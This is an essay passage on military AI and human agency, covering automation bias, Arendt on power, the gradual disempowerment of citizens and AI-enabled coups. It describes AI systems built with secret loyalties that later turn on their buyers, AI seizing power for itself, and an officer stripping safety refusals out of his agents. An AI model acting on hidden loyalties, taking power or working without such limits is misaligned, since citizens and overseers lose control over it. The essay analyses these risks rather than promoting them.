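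In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) are more concerned with intuition. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what others would see only after long reflection, or not at all. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop this ability through education, experience and repeated independent judgement, and that deferring to AI erodes it. They also worry about "algorithmic monoculture", in which many commanders use similar AI systems and so may share the same blind spots. Nobody may then notice a deception that fools the software. An army could lose its variety of opinion even if each commander remained free to disagree.

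This kind of intuition is different from moral judgement. A commander might be superb at spotting the enemy's weak point and have no scruples about harming the village next to it. Such intuition may also be less reliable than its admirers think. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop it reliably only where situations follow regular patterns and feedback lets them learn those patterns. A firefighter may get that experience, but a general who fights one major war in a career probably doesn't. Software might therefore erode valuable intuition in a battery commander but little of value in a general.

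### The ability to do otherwise

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus values human agency for a reason that doesn't depend on skill. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) restates his argument that autonomous weapons replace human agency with artificial agency when force is delivered, so people can no longer revise a decision to kill. A soldier ordered to shoot can still lower his rifle because the man in his sights is wounded or because he pities him, whereas an autonomous weapon would fire if the man matched its target category. The argument is philosophical because it depends only on soldiers being able to decline to fire, however rarely they do.

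The argument has less force against some weapons than others. Nobody can revise the decision to fire an artillery shell once it is in the air, but the shell lands within a minute or so. A loitering munition may circle for hours, and the people it will strike may decide to surrender in that time. The argument has little force when the target is an incoming missile, because there is nobody to spare. Leveringhaus himself no longer thinks the argument is enough to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, and he regards their unpredictability as the more realistic problem. The argument also does not apply directly to decision-support systems, because the commander can still say no, although Schwarz worries that this option may exist in name only.

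The best-known example of a person exercising such an option is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. On 26 September 1983, he was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow when a satellite warning system signalled the launch of one American missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warnings. Petrov later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He had still thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

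Petrov's decision shows that a person can reject a machine's high-confidence warning under extreme pressure. It also supports Schwarz's emphasis on knowledge, because Petrov knew the system's weaknesses and could ask what an American president would hope to achieve with five missiles. He also had information from ground radar, whereas the analyst had only the drone's picture and the software's label.

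Petrov's case doesn't show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. He had no authority to launch missiles, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack. The case also differs from Leveringhaus's example of sparing an enemy out of pity, because Petrov acted on doubts about a report. A program that required confirmation from radar might have produced the same result. The case is famous because he was right, but if the missiles had been real, the same scepticism would have delayed a true warning. One success is therefore weak evidence of how often people should overrule machines.

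### Obedience, atrocity and new skills

Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that colleagues trained to obey orders would have raised the alarm. If he was right, military training was as dangerous that night as the computer. Armies narrowed soldiers' choices long before they had software. Drill teaches soldiers to act without much reflection, and a gun crew that receives only coordinates knows less about its target than a commander looking at a drone's pictures. Schwarz accepts that soldiers have always been parts of a larger war machine.

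In her view, though, a human order is easier to judge than a machine's recommendation. Operators usually know something about their commander's training, preferences and prejudices. If he orders a strike that disadvantages people with darker skin, they may recognise the bias and challenge it, but they may not see the same bias in a program. This argument is convincing for a small unit, but less so for a pilot whose targets come from a headquarters on another continent.

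An operator also has more formal freedom to reject a software recommendation than a soldier has to refuse an order, because rejecting a recommendation isn't disobedience, whereas a soldier who refuses a lawful order may face a court martial. The operator loses this advantage if her superiors expect her to accept the list and punish her for slowing the process down.

A related objection is that soldiers often make snap judgements in combat, so automation would take away little moral reflection. Vallor replies that good snap judgements depend on earlier practice. Rules of engagement can't replace that practice, because someone still has to apply them to situations their drafters didn't foresee.

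Filler reads military history differently and sees AI as intensifying old problems of command, since the telegraph, radio and ballistic missiles also shortened the time for decisions. In his view, a commander who trusts an algorithm without questioning it is no different from one who orders fire on an unverified report. She chooses to surrender her judgement and remains responsible. He compares her to a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she slept. The comparison shows that an army can keep holding commanders responsible, but not that commanders can still choose, since the navy punishes the captain even though she could do nothing at the moment of impact.

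A soldier who is able to do otherwise can also do something worse. Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan without permission and went on a shooting rampage, and prosecutors charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus mentions the case when discussing compensation, but it also counts against any argument that values a soldier's freedom to depart from his orders. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2023) challenges critics who oppose these weapons because machines lack human understanding and compassion. The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and expects that machines could follow the laws of war more consistently than soldiers.

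Filler answers such optimism by saying that machines don't seek revenge but can't recognise mercy either. Schwarz and Neil Renic, replying to Heller in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), predict that war will probably become less humane as people fight alongside autonomous weapons. Who is right depends partly on how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully kill, and how often they kill people they should spare. Investigators sometimes document the killings, but a soldier who holds his fire usually leaves no record, so the evidence probably undercounts acts of mercy.

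A defender of human agency could reply that the freedom to show mercy has value even if soldiers abuse it. This is consistent, but anyone who argues this way gives up the promise that keeping people involved will save lives. An army could also protect mercy without giving soldiers more freedom to kill, for example by letting any one person cancel a strike but requiring two people to start one.

New skills may replace some of the old ones. Vallor suggests that AI could give soldiers better information about morally important features of the battlefield, or show them how their past decisions compare with standards of honour and restraint. Filler expects judgement to move to an earlier stage, when commanders set the limits on what a system may do. Vallor doubts that textbooks or simulators could teach these commanders enough, because neither involves decisions with real consequences. But armies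 have always trained officers largely through exercises, so her doubt also applies to most military education before AI. Even if training succeeds, the people who gain the new skills may not be the ones who lose the old ones. Ten planners who set the limits for thousands of strikes may exercise more moral judgement than any battery commander did, while thousands of soldiers exercise less.

Vallor would automate only those decisions in which human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate, and leave soldiers ample opportunity to practise making the rest. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI. An army could also use their proposal to test the prediction of deskilling, by giving the same difficult cases to officers who had relied on software for several years and to officers who hadn't, with the software switched off for both. Experienced commanders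 could then assess the decisions without knowing who had made them. They might disagree about the right decision, but a large and consistent gap between the groups would be hard to dismiss.

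## The argument that rulers who need fewer people can ignore more of them

The political form of the disempowerment claim is that ordinary people lose political leverage when their ruler needs them less, even if every weapon obeys its commander and every commander obeys the government. Officers who had kept their moral judgement, and had plenty of time to use it, could still serve a government that no longer listened to its citizens. A president who relies on 100,000 soldiers has to avoid orders that too many of them would refuse. If she relies on a few hundred technicians instead, she can consider orders that the soldiers would never have carried out.

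### From Kant's paid soldiers to Arendt's robots

People compared soldiers to machines long before machines could replace them. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant objected that paying men to kill or be killed seems to use them as "mere machines and tools" of the state, which he thought hardly compatible with human rights. He thought it entirely different for citizens to train voluntarily from time to time to defend their country. He also thought a standing army could cost so much that a state would start a war to get rid of the expense.

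Kant's remark about machines could even count in favour of robots, since nobody wrongs a robot by using it as a tool. The political argument draws more on another passage in the same essay, where he expects citizens to hesitate before agreeing to a war that they would have to fight and pay for. A government that fights with machines, and buys them with money that doesn't come from its citizens, removes both reasons to hesitate. But Kant was explaining why states go to war, not arguing that soldiers protect citizens from their own rulers.

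The political theorist Hannah Arendt came much closer to saying that. In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) defined power as people's ability to act together, so it belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. Violence relies on implements and, up to a point, doesn't need many people. She argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a tyrant needs helpers, though perhaps not many, and a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slaves always outnumbered their masters, and she thought the masters kept control less through better weapons than through organised solidarity with one another.

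Arendt used this distinction to explain revolutions. She thought governments have always been so much better armed than their subjects that improvements in weapons make hardly any difference. The outcome depends on whether soldiers and police are prepared to use the weapons. Once they stop obeying, the weapons can change hands, as they did within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution of 1956. During the French student revolt of 1968, President de Gaulle travelled to Germany to see his generals. Arendt thought he went to win their support with concessions, because he could have stayed in Paris if commands had been enough.

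The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button "destroy whomever he pleased". She thought this could be close. In *Reflections on Violence* (1969), an essay version of the book, she passed on a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still need human soldiers and struggle to recruit enough of them.

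The exception is also narrow. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Weakening of Power Through Violence* specifies that the robots would have to be perfectly obedient. Arendt held that violence can destroy power but never create it. She thought the best explanation for the Soviet Union's abandonment of Stalin's methods was that his own officials saw that terror would paralyze the whole country. A ruler with a robot army could shoot farmers who refused to work, but then he would have no harvest. To govern without anyone's support, he would also have to replace the people who grow the food, pay the taxes and keep the records.

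### Rights in exchange for taxes and service

The sociologist Charles Tilly offered an explanation of how rulers' needs could have given ordinary people influence. In a 1982 working paper, he argued that European rulers had to extract resources for war from the populations they controlled, and did so without intending to create national states. People resisted, and Tilly (1985) concluded that their resistance forced would-be rulers to concede protection and limits on their own actions.

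A made-up example shows why a ruler might agree to limits on his power. A king wants 100 in tax from a province. If the villagers hide their grain, his soldiers can still find it, but the search costs 70, so he keeps 30. If he grants an assembly that must approve future taxes, the villagers hand over 80 and collection costs only 10, so he keeps 70. He gains 40 by granting the assembly, and he will do so unless unlimited rule over the province is worth more than that to him. If he then gets a machine that finds all the grain at a cost of 10, he keeps 90 without an assembly, and granting one would leave him 20 worse off.

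The same reasoning applies to military service. Revolutionary France expanded conscription in 1793, soon after introducing manhood suffrage. This fits the idea of a bargain, although the timing alone can't show that one caused the other.

Scholars disagree about whether such bargains explain much. In *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015), the political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis rejects the usual "bargaining model of representation", in which people grant taxes in return for a say in government. She argues that representation depended on rulers who were already strong enough to tax the nobility. *No Taxation without Administration* shows how tax-funded states could have arisen solely because rulers got better at assessing wealth. Taxpayers had little reason to trust a Crown that controlled its own spending, and the Crown did not know how much they owned. The paper also notes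 that elites often shifted the tax burden onto peasants and townspeople.

These rival accounts weaken the idea that being needed is enough to secure rights. Peasants fed and paid for most European kingdoms but had little say in any of them. A person has leverage only if she can withhold what the ruler needs, which usually requires others to withhold it too. But the accounts don't make automation look safer. If rulers raised more money mainly by learning what people owned, then software that finds hidden income continues an old trend, and rulers don't have to concede anything for it.

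### A slow loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from armies to the economy, culture and the state as a whole. They distinguish explicit influence over institutions, such as voting, from the implicit influence people have because institutions can't run without them. They think the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Even autocrats have needed educated workers, and the paper gives the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where investment in schooling and the rule of law helped bring about democracy after two generations.

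Tax is the simplest case. If AI systems eventually do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the profits they generate, and governments will lose one of their main reasons to keep citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of rentier states, which live largely on oil or other outside income. Governments of rentier states can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

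A government also depends on its population for police and soldiers. It can't do too much harm to the people it recruits from, because its forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, while surveillance software could help the authorities stop a protest before it gathered. Officials have also always used discretion in applying laws. If software drafts and interprets laws, they may become too complicated for citizens to use without software of their own. Arendt had already called bureaucracy "rule by Nobody" and thought it was in one sense the most tyrannical form of government, because no one is left to answer for what it does.

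This could happen without a plot, because governments have ordinary reasons to automate, such as keeping up with rivals and saving money. They may also like automated officials that never take bribes or build a following of their own. The results could be popular. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, better services and regular elections, but where citizens have less and less effect on what the government does. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to keep basic freedoms or even to meet their basic needs.

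Relative disempowerment is hard to detect because a country where citizens have lost their influence may look much like one where they are content. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as the share of national income that goes to AI, separately from labour and capital. A more direct test of citizens' influence would be whether governments still change course when many people strike, protest or vote against a policy.

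The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway found large amounts of oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before the money arrived. Rentier states also still depend on human police and soldiers, so they show only what happens when one kind of dependence weakens. On tax, Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received around 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Their argument about revenue is therefore a forecast about AI that can replace most workers, but an army can automate much of its work much sooner.

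*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* includes gradual disempowerment among the dangers that arms control should address. A treaty between governments seems unlikely to address it. Two rivals may both want to avoid an accidental war, but neither has the same reason to stop the other from acquiring domestic police who never refuse an order, and both might want such police themselves.

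### A sudden seizure of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a much faster loss. A coup normally requires many people to cooperate. Officers must move troops, soldiers must hold buildings, and officials must keep working for the new government. Any of them might refuse, stall or warn somebody. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace these people, so that a small group or even one person could take power, including in an established democracy.

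They describe several ways this could happen. A head of government could staff the army and ministries with AI systems loyal to her personally. The leader of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its products, such as military robots that pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Officials with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them for hacking, strategy and weapons design to become strong enough to take over.

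A coup and a slow loss of influence would call for different defences. Citizens who lose influence gradually may have decades to respond but no clear moment when they should. Everybody can see a coup once it has happened, but by then it may be too late to stop it. A gradual loss of influence can also make a coup easier. A government that automates its army to save money may not intend a coup, but its successor inherits an army in which far fewer people would have to agree to one.

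The plotters would still depend on the AI. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one contributor points out that they would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. The AI might then take power for itself. This gives a cautious plotter a reason to hold back, but citizens lose their say in either case. The risk also applies only to AI that can pursue goals of its own, not to a loitering munition that follows its programming.

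### How many people have to agree

Suppose a president orders troops to fire on a crowd, the order needs all *n* people to carry it out, and each of them independently refuses with probability 0.05. All of them obey with probability 0.95ⁿ, so the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which rises with *n*.

| People needed | Chance that all obey | Chance of at least one refusal |
|---|---|---|
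| 100 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 30 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 86% | 14% |

The order would almost certainly fail if it needed 100 people, but it would very likely succeed if software let three people do the same work, even though each person would be just as likely to refuse. For three people to block it as reliably as 100, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.82.

This exaggerates the protection that a large army offers, because commanders rarely need everyone. If the president has 100 soldiers and needs only 80, the order fails only if at least 21 refuse. If each soldier independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance of that is less than one in a million. The high figure in the table is a better guide to leaks than to refusals, since one person who calls a journalist or a judge may be enough.

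Real refusals aren't independent either. Soldiers in a unit have had the same training, hear the same rumours and watch one another. In the extreme case, all 100 refuse together with probability 0.05 and otherwise all obey. Each soldier is as likely to refuse as before, but an order now fails 5 per cent of the time whether it needs all 100 or only three, so cutting the number of people makes no difference. If the president has soldiers to spare, however, acting together helps them to stop her. The order that needed 80 out of 100 had almost no chance of failing when soldiers decided separately, and it now fails 5 per cent of the time.

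People's decisions to act can also depend on how many others have already acted. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how this could work in a riot, and his reasoning applies equally to a mutiny. Among 100 soldiers, one might refuse orders whatever the others do, another after seeing one refusal, a third after seeing two, and so on until all 100 have refused. But if the second soldier waits for two refusals instead of one, only the first soldier refuses. So two nearly identical armies can behave very differently, which may be why the collapse of a government's forces so often comes as a surprise. Arendt similarly thought that obedience depends on opinion and on how many people share it.

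Three operators in a locked room have few others whose example they could follow. The president can also choose them carefully, which she can't do with 100,000 soldiers. If she finds three loyalists who would each refuse with probability 0.001, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 14 per cent to 0.3 per cent. This selection may matter more than the smaller number of people. But even carefully chosen operators could threaten her. If any one of them can stop the army, each can ask for a great deal not to, and together they might replace her. The operators would then have some of the leverage that soldiers lost, but the citizens in the crowd would have none of it. Engineers might restore some protection by building machines to refuse unlawful orders, but somebody would have to decide what counts as unlawful and who can change the setting.

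### Votes, courts and property

Citizens have sources of power besides being useful. They can vote a government out, sue it or own things that it may not take. Proponents of the argument usually reply that all of these depend on enforcement. If a court orders the president to release a prisoner, a guard has to open the door, and if only the president controls the locks, the ruling may have no effect. But the law can also determine who controls the locks. A legislature could require a judge's consent for certain uses of automated police, or divide control between officials who don't owe their jobs to the president. Elections and courts can therefore protect people if they are used to set such conditions before people need the protection.

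Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions will check one another in this way. An institution can use its influence over another for good or ill. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to shape both government policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. If AI reduces wages and the state makes up the difference with payments to everyone, people keep their incomes but come to depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The form of the remedy therefore matters. Citizens who own voting shares in the companies that run the machines are in a stronger position than citizens who receive a monthly payment that a minister can stop. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might prosper by owning capital, but still expect them to lose relative influence over economic decisions.

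Drones need batteries, chips, mechanics and electricity, so a ruler who replaced her soldiers with machines would still need the people who supply these things. This is true of every automated force today, but citizens may still lose their leverage. A ruler who depends on a chip factory abroad has to please a foreign company or its government, and she can afford to pay a few hundred mechanics very well. Workers at a port or a power station might gain leverage if they could stop the army by going on strike and she could not replace them quickly, but most people have jobs that an automated army doesn't need.

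A more hopeful objection is that rulers may care about citizens they don't need. Leaders may have moral or religious convictions, or want people to admire them. Many states protect prisoners and severely disabled people, although they hardly depend on either group for work, taxes or military service. These protections are evidence against any version of the argument in which rulers respond only to pressure. But they exist mostly in countries where many other people have leverage and insist on them, so they can't show how a government would behave if nobody had leverage. A kind ruler might also make her people comfortable without giving them a say, and her successor might be less kind.

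Rulers can also harm people because they need them. Kings who needed soldiers often took them by force, and slave owners depended entirely on slaves who had no rights. If an army of machines allows a government to end conscription, young people may lose some of their influence over it, but each person who would have been conscripted gains a year or two to study, work or spend as they choose.

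## The argument that delegation to machines extends human choice

Young people who escape conscription because machines fight in their place have more choices than before. Some critics of the claim that empowering machines disempowers people see gains like this as the usual result of delegation. They argue that power is not a fixed sum, so people don't have to lose whatever power machines gain. They think a commander who sets an aim and some limits, then leaves the details to machines, may achieve more of what she chose than if she had decided every detail herself.

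Suppose the commander in the artillery example wants to keep a bridge standing for two days without endangering a village clinic. With a staff of twelve, she can watch one approach road and has to guess about the other three. Software could watch all four, move her drones as the enemy moves and keep every shell at least 500 metres from the clinic. She would no longer choose where each drone goes, but that choice mattered to her only as a way to protect the bridge.

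The defending commander gains less if the enemy has the same software, because the bridge's survival also depends on what the attacker does. If both armies improve, they may end up about where they started. But the two commanders' aims don't conflict over protecting the clinic, so both could get more of what they want there.

### Command by stated intent

Armies already delegate to people in this way. Under what US doctrine calls mission command, a commander explains what she wants to achieve and why, and her subordinates work out how. The Army's definition, which War on the Rocks summarises, includes competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative.

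In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a US Air Force cyber officer, proposes commanding AI agents in the same way. An agent here is a language model with tools, memory and the ability to plan. Nichols wants trial units of ten people, with agents doing everything else. A lawyer would set boundaries before each mission, and five sergeants would turn the commander's intent into standards. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use missiles, shells or other physical force.

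His own experience comes from a hobby. Dozens of agents in his basement look for underpriced computer hardware and buy it before resellers can, even when the agents can't reach him. He admits that this experience doesn't apply to combat, since his agents' failures only cost him money. He also cites tests by the research organisation METR, which show how uneven an agent's abilities can be. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A colonel who knows that a captain can plan an overnight raid can assume he can also read a map, but she would have to check an agent for both abilities.

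Mission command also divides choices between people, with the colonel choosing the aim and the captain choosing the method. If an agent replaces the captain, the colonel keeps her gain, but no person makes the captain's choices any more. Nichols notes the related problem that commanders can delegate tasks to agents but not accountability, because an agent has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. He concludes that the commander must take responsibility for all the risk. This would stop officers from blaming their software, but it would also make one person answer for decisions that a whole staff used to make.

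Captains who keep their jobs might gain or lose authority. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that senior commanders with far more data must reconsider how they distribute authority. A general who can see what a captain sees might delegate more to him, or might make the decision herself. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* is optimistic, and opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer whose display shows only enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores. He knows more than an officer with a paper map, but software selects the information he sees.

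### Cases that nobody foresaw

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, takes command by intent much further in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). He expects AI to control the opening battles of future wars because people will be too slow. People would still decide whether to start a war, but the commander's last order to the system would be her statement of intent, probably tens of thousands of pages long. Past war plans could leave many moral limits unstated because commanders trusted people to supply them. Lacey's machines would pursue the intent ruthlessly, so it would have to include those limits from the start.

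Lacey forecasts what AI could do once it matches people at every mental task, but simpler systems also need instructions in advance. Suppose twenty yes-or-no circumstances could each affect whether a strike is acceptable, such as whether a school is open or an ambulance is nearby. They can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. At fifty cases a page, a full list would take about 21,000 pages, roughly the length Lacey has in mind. Ten more circumstances would increase it to more than 21 million pages.

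An order therefore has to rely on principles, and somebody or something has to apply them. Suppose on the second day at the bridge, families take shelter in a school that the map shows as closed. The order protects the clinic but doesn't mention the school. A captain who has served with the commander would know that she wouldn't want the school shelled. A fixed rule about clinics wouldn't cover the school, but a language model might infer from the order's purpose that it should be spared. A defender of delegation can therefore admit that the commander didn't foresee the case, but argue that she chose to rely on the software's interpretation as she would have relied on the captain's.

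That is a real choice only if she has good reason to expect a sensible interpretation. Lacey accepts that AI may be brittle in situations outside its training data. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Agentic Database and Military Command* treats behaviour that nobody programmed or anticipated as a critical problem, because it can exceed the commander's intent. The discretion could also be very broad. Lacey's agents might respond to heavy losses by abandoning operations in the Taiwan Strait, a decision that a president would be very unlikely to consider a detail of execution.

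Another difficulty is that a commander might approve a very long order without reading it, which is little better than approving a target in nine seconds. At two minutes a page, one person would need about four months of full working days to read 20,000 pages. Lacey expects teams of people and AI to keep revising the plan, and to run thousands of simulations before offering staff officers the most promising options. But the commander has time to get help. Forty officers could divide the pages, finish in about two days, and then rehearse the plan in exercises. Intent written in advance can preserve human choice if people understand the plan well enough to change it.

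A commander may be unable to reverse a decision once a mission begins. Nichols wants agents to keep working when they lose contact with their commander, but the commander can't recall them until contact is restored. Agents that run the same model may also share its blind spots, so a thousand of them might misunderstand an order in the same way. Nichols replies that engineers who find a flaw in one copy can correct the others, but this helps only if they find the flaw in time.

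### Decisions that designers made earlier

The philosopher Michael Robillard has a different reason for doubting that machines take decisions away from people. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked who should answer for an atrocity involving an autonomous weapon. Some philosophers argue that neither the programmers, the commanders nor the machine could justly be held responsible, and they call this a responsibility gap.

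Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, replies that a weapon either is a moral agent or isn't. If it can respond to moral reasons, it bears some of the responsibility, and it may have rights that people violate by making it fight. If it can't, its apparent decisions come from the people who designed and deployed it. Those people are responsible to the extent that they knew, or should have known, what harm they were contributing to and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it is an accident like any other equipment failure. Robillard thinks the second description is probably right, and concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He compares such a weapon to an institution that runs its procedures with software instead of office workers.

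If he is right, humanity can't lose agency to a weapon that has none. But particular people can still lose it to other people. Suppose the designers of the targeting software set it to report anything it labels a launcher with at least 90 per cent confidence. The lorry under the trees scored 91, so the commander saw it. She wouldn't have seen it if the threshold had been 95. An engineer who left the company three years ago may have chosen that number by weighing missed launchers against false alarms in general. A human made the choice, but it wasn't the commander, and she may not know the setting exists.

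An army could tell commanders about the settings and let them make changes, which would turn such earlier choices into choices by the people now responsible. Robillard would welcome the scrutiny, because he thinks talk of a responsibility gap discourages people from asking whether they were at fault.

This is harder with software that learns. The programmers of a chess engine choose its goal and how to train it, but it may beat them with moves they could never have found. They are responsible for building it, but it would be odd to say they chose to sacrifice a bishop on move twenty. Similarly, Robillard can hold people responsible for the risk that a weapon will hit a school without showing that anyone decided to hit that school. A reader commented on his essay that, with so many contributors, it may be very difficult in practice to work out who should have known what.

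### Machines without fear or anger

Governments have already chosen, by treaty, to limit what their soldiers may do in war. If machines kept to those limits more reliably than soldiers do, delegating to them would carry out that choice more fully. Arkin gives several reasons to expect machines to be more reliable in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is surer of its target. Engineers can build it without fear or anger. It could also avoid the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

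Arkin's evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants. This is good evidence that anger matters, but a machine that selects targets wouldn't replace a soldier who kicks someone during a house search.

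The evidence about machines was much thinner. Arkin acknowledged that engineers still had to put the laws of war into a form machines could use and build systems that could tell fighters from civilians. An army can also get some of the benefits without autonomy, because a drone pilot thousands of kilometres away doesn't have to shoot first to save his own life. But Arkin warned that distance can numb people to killing.

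He also lists reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, recklessness, ethnic cleansing, forcing a population to comply and a calculation that the killing will help win the war. Arkin says that such thinking is alien to AI. But leaders often have the last three motives, and a leader who wanted to clear a valley of its inhabitants could order machines to do it, and the machines would not need to be angry.

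Arkin cites the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 per cent of the Second World War soldiers in one set of interviews had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the opportunity. Arkin presents this as a failure to make soldiers fight, but it could also mean that many of them chose not to kill, which would support the other side. The statistic is weak evidence for either view, because the historian Roger Spiller concluded in 1988 that Marshall had probably invented his figures.

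Even if Arkin is right about outcomes, he may not have answered an objection about agency. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians and spare five enemies they could lawfully have killed, while machines would wrongly kill ten civilians and spare no enemies. With machines, 20 more civilians would survive and could go on making choices, but five more enemies would die. Anyone who still prefers soldiers because people should make these decisions has to think that keeping the decisions in human hands is worth a net loss of 15 lives.

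Better outcomes answer part of the complaint that military machines disempower people, because people whose lives are saved can go on making choices. But better outcomes don't help a citizen who fears a government that can use force without soldiers who might refuse its orders. *Robots and Respect*, a later article by Sparrow, grants that the case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged, but still defends the intuition that something is ethically wrong with it.

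### Soldiers out of danger

The philosopher Bradley Strawser is more concerned with soldiers' safety. *Killing from a Safe Distance* quotes his "principle of unnecessary risk". Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps in a way that safer means can't. The means must also not violate justice or make the world worse. Strawser infers a duty to use uncrewed aircraft. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes his view that these aircraft are part of a long history of moving warriors further from their enemies.

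This is a strong reply on behalf of soldiers. But the principle takes a good goal as given, so it doesn't restore the hesitation about going to war that Kant expected from citizens who would have to fight it themselves.

The principle also concerns where people are, not who decides. Strawser opposes autonomous drones, and told UConn Today in *Zeroing in on Drones* that "you need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible". That position is harder to reconcile with the principle when remote operators are in danger, as many Ukrainian drone crews are. If an autonomous drone would let them leave the front, the principle seems to require using one, unless removing human judgement is unjust or makes the world worse. Strawser needs a separate argument to show that it is unjust or does make the world worse. He made one with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, but Robillard's journal article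 *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects it.

### People as a bottleneck

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that keeping people in a fast decision system can make the system work worse. The title refers to an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, they hide unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, clothes and a hat. The supervisor sees none and orders the belt to go faster.

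Hill and Gerras expect overloaded officers to improvise too. These officers may approve recommendations in bundles without knowing what each contains, accept the software's advice without checking it, or change its settings without permission, for example to lower the priority of some decisions or let the software handle more of them. Hill and Gerras fear that such changes could lead to the "normal accidents" Perrow described. Meanwhile, senior leaders may believe that people are still in control.

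Much of this supports the disempowerment claim, because an officer who approves unread bundles isn't really choosing. Hill and Gerras differ mainly in their remedy, which is to let machines make lethal decisions themselves. But an army could also slow the process. The commander with forty targets could ask for only the ten most important, and accept that some launchers will escape. Some improvisation may also be good judgement. An officer who gives herself extra time on a strike near a school probably thinks it deserves more thought. If the system let her take that time openly, other units could adjust.

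They also report research by Shane Schweitzer and colleagues, in which people saw job applicants as less capable of complex thoughts and emotions if they believed an algorithm had selected them. If the same applies to targets, a person who approves a machine's list may care less about the people on it. Hill and Gerras suggest that a machine designed to limit human harm could then make more compassionate choices than a person with an ordinary decision aid. However, hiring is very different from targeting. In a later essay, *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras say that testing rather than speculation should settle whether machines can outperform human experts.

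### When commanders gain and citizens don't

A defender of delegation might say that in a democracy, machines that follow the government's orders would extend the choices of citizens as well as commanders. Voters choose the government, which sets the armed forces' aims. Soldiers who refuse to cooperate can defeat the voters' choice, as the Chilean armed forces did when they overthrew an elected president in 1973.

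But this argument holds only while the government answers to its voters. Hill and Gerras expect authoritarian regimes to want autonomous systems partly as protection against their own soldiers. An elected president who planned to stay in office after losing an election would have the same reason to want them.

Some AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests. Nichols edits these refusals out of his agents. He proposes that military engineers do the same and retrain the models on the law of war, and that officials from the armed services certify the models. This would let commanders carry out more of their choices, but it would also remove a limit that neither they nor the president controlled. A company's refusals are a poor substitute for a soldier's conscience, since the company may add them to avoid liability or to obey a foreign government. But if the armed services both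 write and certify the new limits, citizens have to trust the services to restrain themselves.

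## The argument that institutions decide how much choice remains

Whether citizens can trust the armed services to restrain themselves depends on how those services work. Some critics of the disempowerment claim argue similarly that the same military machine can give people more or less choice, depending on the organisation around it.

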